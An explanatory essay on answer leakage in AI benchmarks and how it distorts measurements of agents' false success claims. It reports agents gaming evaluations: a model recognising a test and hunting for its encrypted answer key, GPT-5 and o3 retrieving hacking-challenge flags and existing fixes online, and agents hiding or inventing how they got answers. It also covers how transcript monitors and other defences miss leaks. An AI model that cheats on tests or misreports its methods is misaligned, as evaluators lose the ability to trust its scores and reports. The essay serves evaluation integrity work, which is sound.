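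The flyingpenguin post objects to the word "decrypted". OpenAI had published the key alongside the data, so the post prefers "obfuscation" and accuses Anthropic of making a simple lookup sound like codebreaking. It also points out that login requirements, which are real access controls, blocked six other attempts. The post is right about how little the encryption protected the answers, and the case doesn't show that a model can break strong encryption. But the model's behaviour still matters to testers, because the model recognised a test and looked for the answers, and it might do the same where the answers have no protection at all.

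Whether this was cheating depends on the definition. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, counts any solution that violates the tester's intent as cheating, regardless of what the model understood (NIST, *Background*). That rule is sensible for deciding whether a score is valid, but whether the agent was honest depends on what it said about how it got the answer.

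### Five routes to the answer

An answer can leak before the test begins, through the model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for such leaks in base models, which have learned only to continue text. It gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let the model keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other questions from the same test, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, with their reference solutions, and copied the misspelling "examble". DeepSeek's base model reproduced 9%. These figures are lower limits on how much the models had memorised, because a model may have memorised a problem without reciting it.

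The models that people use have the same problem. SWE-bench Verified asks agents to fix real bugs in public software. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem, for some of the tasks.

Agents can also find answers on the web during the test. CAISI used an AI tool to search the logs of its past tests for cheating, and people confirmed the cases reported in NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations*. On 40 hacking challenges, GPT-5 found the secret string or a walkthrough online three times and o3 did so once. On 498 software repairs, o3 twice looked up a newer version of the code that already contained the fix. The cases are few and the models are old, but GPT-5 and o3 were among the newest and most capable that CAISI had checked.

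Leaks are much more common where people have copied a test widely. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested research agents on six sets of medical questions, many of them from old exams. On one set, one agent retrieved the answer to nearly a quarter of the questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another set. Yet Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by at most 4%. One likely reason is that the agents could already answer many of the questions. On the set with the most leaks, their main agent got 72% right without searching the web.

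The testing company Scale AI measured a larger effect when it blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many tests. NIST reports that performance fell by about 15% but doesn't say which questions this figure covers. If it covers only questions with a leaked answer, the effect on the whole test would be much smaller. Blocking a site can also remove material that an agent could have used legitimately.

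Sometimes the tester leaves the answer in the agent's working files. CAISI accidentally included a solution string for a hacking challenge in a configuration file, and agents found it. Software projects also keep a history of changes, which may include the fix the agent is supposed to work out. CAISI saw Claude Opus 4 reading later changes in such histories, but the model did not read the actual fix in any of these cases.

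Human operators can give answers away without meaning to. If an operator knows the answer to a yes-or-no question and asks "Are you sure?" only when the agent is wrong, the agent can get every question right on the second try. Eight of First Proof's ten questions in February were yes-or-no questions. OpenAI's staff did not have the answers then, but they passed on experts' requests for clarification, which could have shown the model which steps were weak. A log of the agent's actions will not show such hints unless it also includes every message from the operator.

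Finally, organisers often publish the answers after a test, so anyone who reuses the test has to keep agents away from them. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) used 16 of the solutions from First Proof's June batch to test whether AI can find errors in proofs. The referees' reports, which list the errors, were already online, so the team banned GitHub and the First Proof website and checked which sites the agents had visited. Neither precaution would help if a model had been trained on the reports.

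### How a leak changes the false-claim rate

Suppose an agent claims success on half of the problems it cannot solve. A tester gives it 100 problems that are beyond it, but the answers to 40 have leaked, and the agent finds and submits all 40. It falsely claims success on 30 of the other 60. The tester divides 30 by 100 and reports a false-claim rate of 30% instead of 50%.

A tester who doesn't know which problems are beyond the agent would count the 40 problems with leaked answers as solved and calculate the bluffing rate from the other 60. The result, 50%, is correct only because the leaks happened to be split evenly between problems where the agent would have bluffed and problems where it would have admitted failure.

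| Where the 40 leaks fall | False claims left | Share of all 100 | Share of the 60 that look unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 30 | 30% | 50% |
| Only where the agent would have bluffed | 10 | 10% | 17% |
| Only where it would have admitted failure | 50 | 50% | 83% |

There is little reason to expect leaks to be spread evenly across problems. An agent that solves a problem quickly has no need to look for an answer sheet, while one that has searched for hours may start to consider whether the question comes from a test, as Opus 4.6 did. Leaks may therefore be most common on the problems an agent cannot solve, which testers need for measuring honesty. Even a leak on 3% of all questions could affect nearly a third of the agent's failures if it would otherwise fail on 10%.

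These calculations also treat the 40 leaked answers as honest reports. If the agent presented all 40 as its own work, 70 of its 100 reports would be false, more than twice as many as the tester counted.

### A right answer with a false explanation

An agent that looks up an answer has not necessarily done anything dishonest. Most users would be delighted if their agent found a published solution. The two men who found the Kryptos plaintext in an archive told everyone where they had got it, and GPT-5's references to old solutions of Erdős problems were useful until an executive announced them as new. Dishonesty comes in when the agent misdescribes where the answer came from. For example, suppose an agent has to find the town to which a certain lighthouse keeper retired, and comes across the test's answer key:

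| What the agent writes | How to judge it |
|---|---|
| "Whitby. I found this in a published answer key." | Honest |
| "Whitby." | An omission, if the task asked how the agent found the answer |
| "Whitby. I traced the keeper through two parish registers." | A false claim about method, if it never opened the registers |
| "Whitby. I found this in an answer key and confirmed it in a parish register." | Honest, and more useful, if it did open the register |

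All four reports give the right town, but the invented search could lead a reader to trust the agent's next answer or spend a day looking for the registers. An invented method for a cipher would do more harm, because other people would try it on other ciphers.

If the agent found the answer during the run, readers can use the log to detect a false explanation. Wang and colleagues compared the answer an agent would have given just before reading a leaked answer with the one it gave just after. In one case, the agent found the answer on the homework site Chegg, abandoned its own reasoning and adopted what it had read. If it had then claimed to have derived the answer, readers could have seen from the log that it read the answer first.

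The log helps less when the answer comes from the model's memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that one model, MiniMax M2.5, could answer 44.5% of BrowseComp's questions within four attempts without any tools. The model may have learned the facts from other training data without having seen the test. When agents had a search engine, more than half of their queries started from a name or fact that they had come up with rather than found in the results. An agent that writes "my search led me to Whitby" may therefore have thought of Whitby first and searched only for confirmation. A tester can find where "Whitby" first appears in the log, but can't tell from that where the guess came from.

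A tester could directly measure whether agents disclose that they looked up an answer by planting a wrong one on a page that only the agents in the test can reach. The task should also ask agents how they got their answers. An agent that reports the planted answer and names the page has made an honest mistake. If it gives a detailed derivation instead, the derivation is almost certainly invented, because sound work would have produced a different answer.

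### What each defence can stop

| Defence | Leaks in training data | Leaks through web search | Answers left in files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh problems | Stops them until publication | Stops them until publication | No effect |
| Encryption with a secret key | Stops them for the encrypted copy | Stops them for the encrypted copy | Stops them if the files are encrypted |
| Marker strings | Depend on developers' filters | No effect | No effect |
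| Offline runs | No effect | Stop them | No effect |
| Transcript review | Seldom detects them | Detects most | Detects most |
| Altered twins | Reveal them | Reveal copying from the original | Reveal leftovers from the original |
| Models from before and after publication | Reveals them | No effect | No effect |

Fresh problems are the most reliable defence against leaked answers and one of the most laborious. *LiveBrowseComp* has 335 questions, written by trained annotators, that each depend on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. Three other people tried to answer each candidate question, and the team dropped it if any of them succeeded within half an hour. If they all used the full half hour, this step alone took about 500 hours for the 335 questions that survived. Without tools, every model answered fewer than 2% of the questions. With a search engine, the models scored 25 to 40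 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed about as much effort for both. But the team has put its questions on Hugging Face, so they will now start to leak too.

New problems also have more undiscovered faults than old ones. After OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro and estimated in *Separating signal from noise* that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A broken task can make an honest agent look dishonest, because the agent may follow the instructions, report that it did, and still fail the check.

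Encryption protects an answer only while the tester keeps the key secret, as First Proof did for about a week in February. While the key is secret, nobody else can grade an agent unless the tester runs a checking service like the one for K4. Most testers want other people to use their tests, so they eventually share the key, and a single user who posts a decrypted copy removes the protection for everyone.

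A marker string is a unique piece of text that testers put in a test's files so that developers can recognise the files and remove them from training data. Adding one takes little effort, but it works only if developers filter for it, and it is lost when somebody copies just a question into a forum post. A model that can reproduce the marker has probably trained on the files, but one that can't may still have trained on copies without the marker.

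CAISI now runs its coding tests offline. In its hacking tests, agents can install software but can visit only a short list of approved sites, according to NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. These limits also block some legitimate help, such as documentation. They would hamper research agents more, since reading the literature is part of their job, and BrowseComp consists entirely of web search. For Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Anthropic uses a milder method and blocks only sites known to discuss the questions. Such a list is always out of date, and Anthropic had to extend its list for BrowseComp after the agents had already found the leaks.

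Reviewing transcripts lets testers give agents web access and still catch many leaks afterwards. For Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every transcript and people checked the ones it flagged, but Anthropic later found three cases this process had missed. Wang and colleagues' detector found 83.3% of the leaked answers in one dataset without a false alarm. In the example of 100 problems, a detector that good would find 33 of the 40 leaks. Removing those 33 problems would leave 30 false claims on 67 problems, a rate of 45%, which is much closer to the true 50% than the original 30%. NIST adds that AI reviewers did better when they had the intended solutions, but each extra copy of the solutions can also leak.

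An altered twin is a new version of an old problem with a different answer, such as a second letter in the same type of cipher with a new key. An agent that submits the memorised old plaintext for the new letter can be caught, because no working key decrypts the new letter to that text. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares 89 programming tasks with altered versions of them. The success rate of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the altered versions, and that of Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops suggest memorisation but don't prove it, since the altered tasks may be harder. Someone also has to write and check a new answer for every twin.

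If a test has been public for some time, a tester can compare a model trained before its publication with one trained afterwards. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also makes a similar comparison of two Kimi models, counting how often each one stated rules that appear only in a test's hidden grading code. Kimi K3.1 Pro did so on 9 of 63 tasks while solving them, and the older Kimi K3 did so on 1. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. However, a more capable model may also be better at guessing the rules. For example, one rule concerned the ranges of the four voices in a choir, which are fairly standard. An earlier audit by Schaeffer and Räuker is stronger evidence, because Kimi K3.1 kept following a hidden rule even after they edited the task to contradict it.

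Twins and older models are most useful together. Suppose the older model solves 30% of the original puzzles and 28% of the twins, while the newer one solves 70% and 45%. The older model cannot have memorised the originals, so its 2-point gap shows how much harder the twins are. The newer model's gap is 25 points, and about 23 of those are probably due to leaks. The same comparison works for honesty: if the newer model makes far fewer false claims on the originals than on the twins, the tester should rely on the rate from the twins. The tester needs a trustworthy training cutoff and access to the older model, which its developer may have withdrawn.
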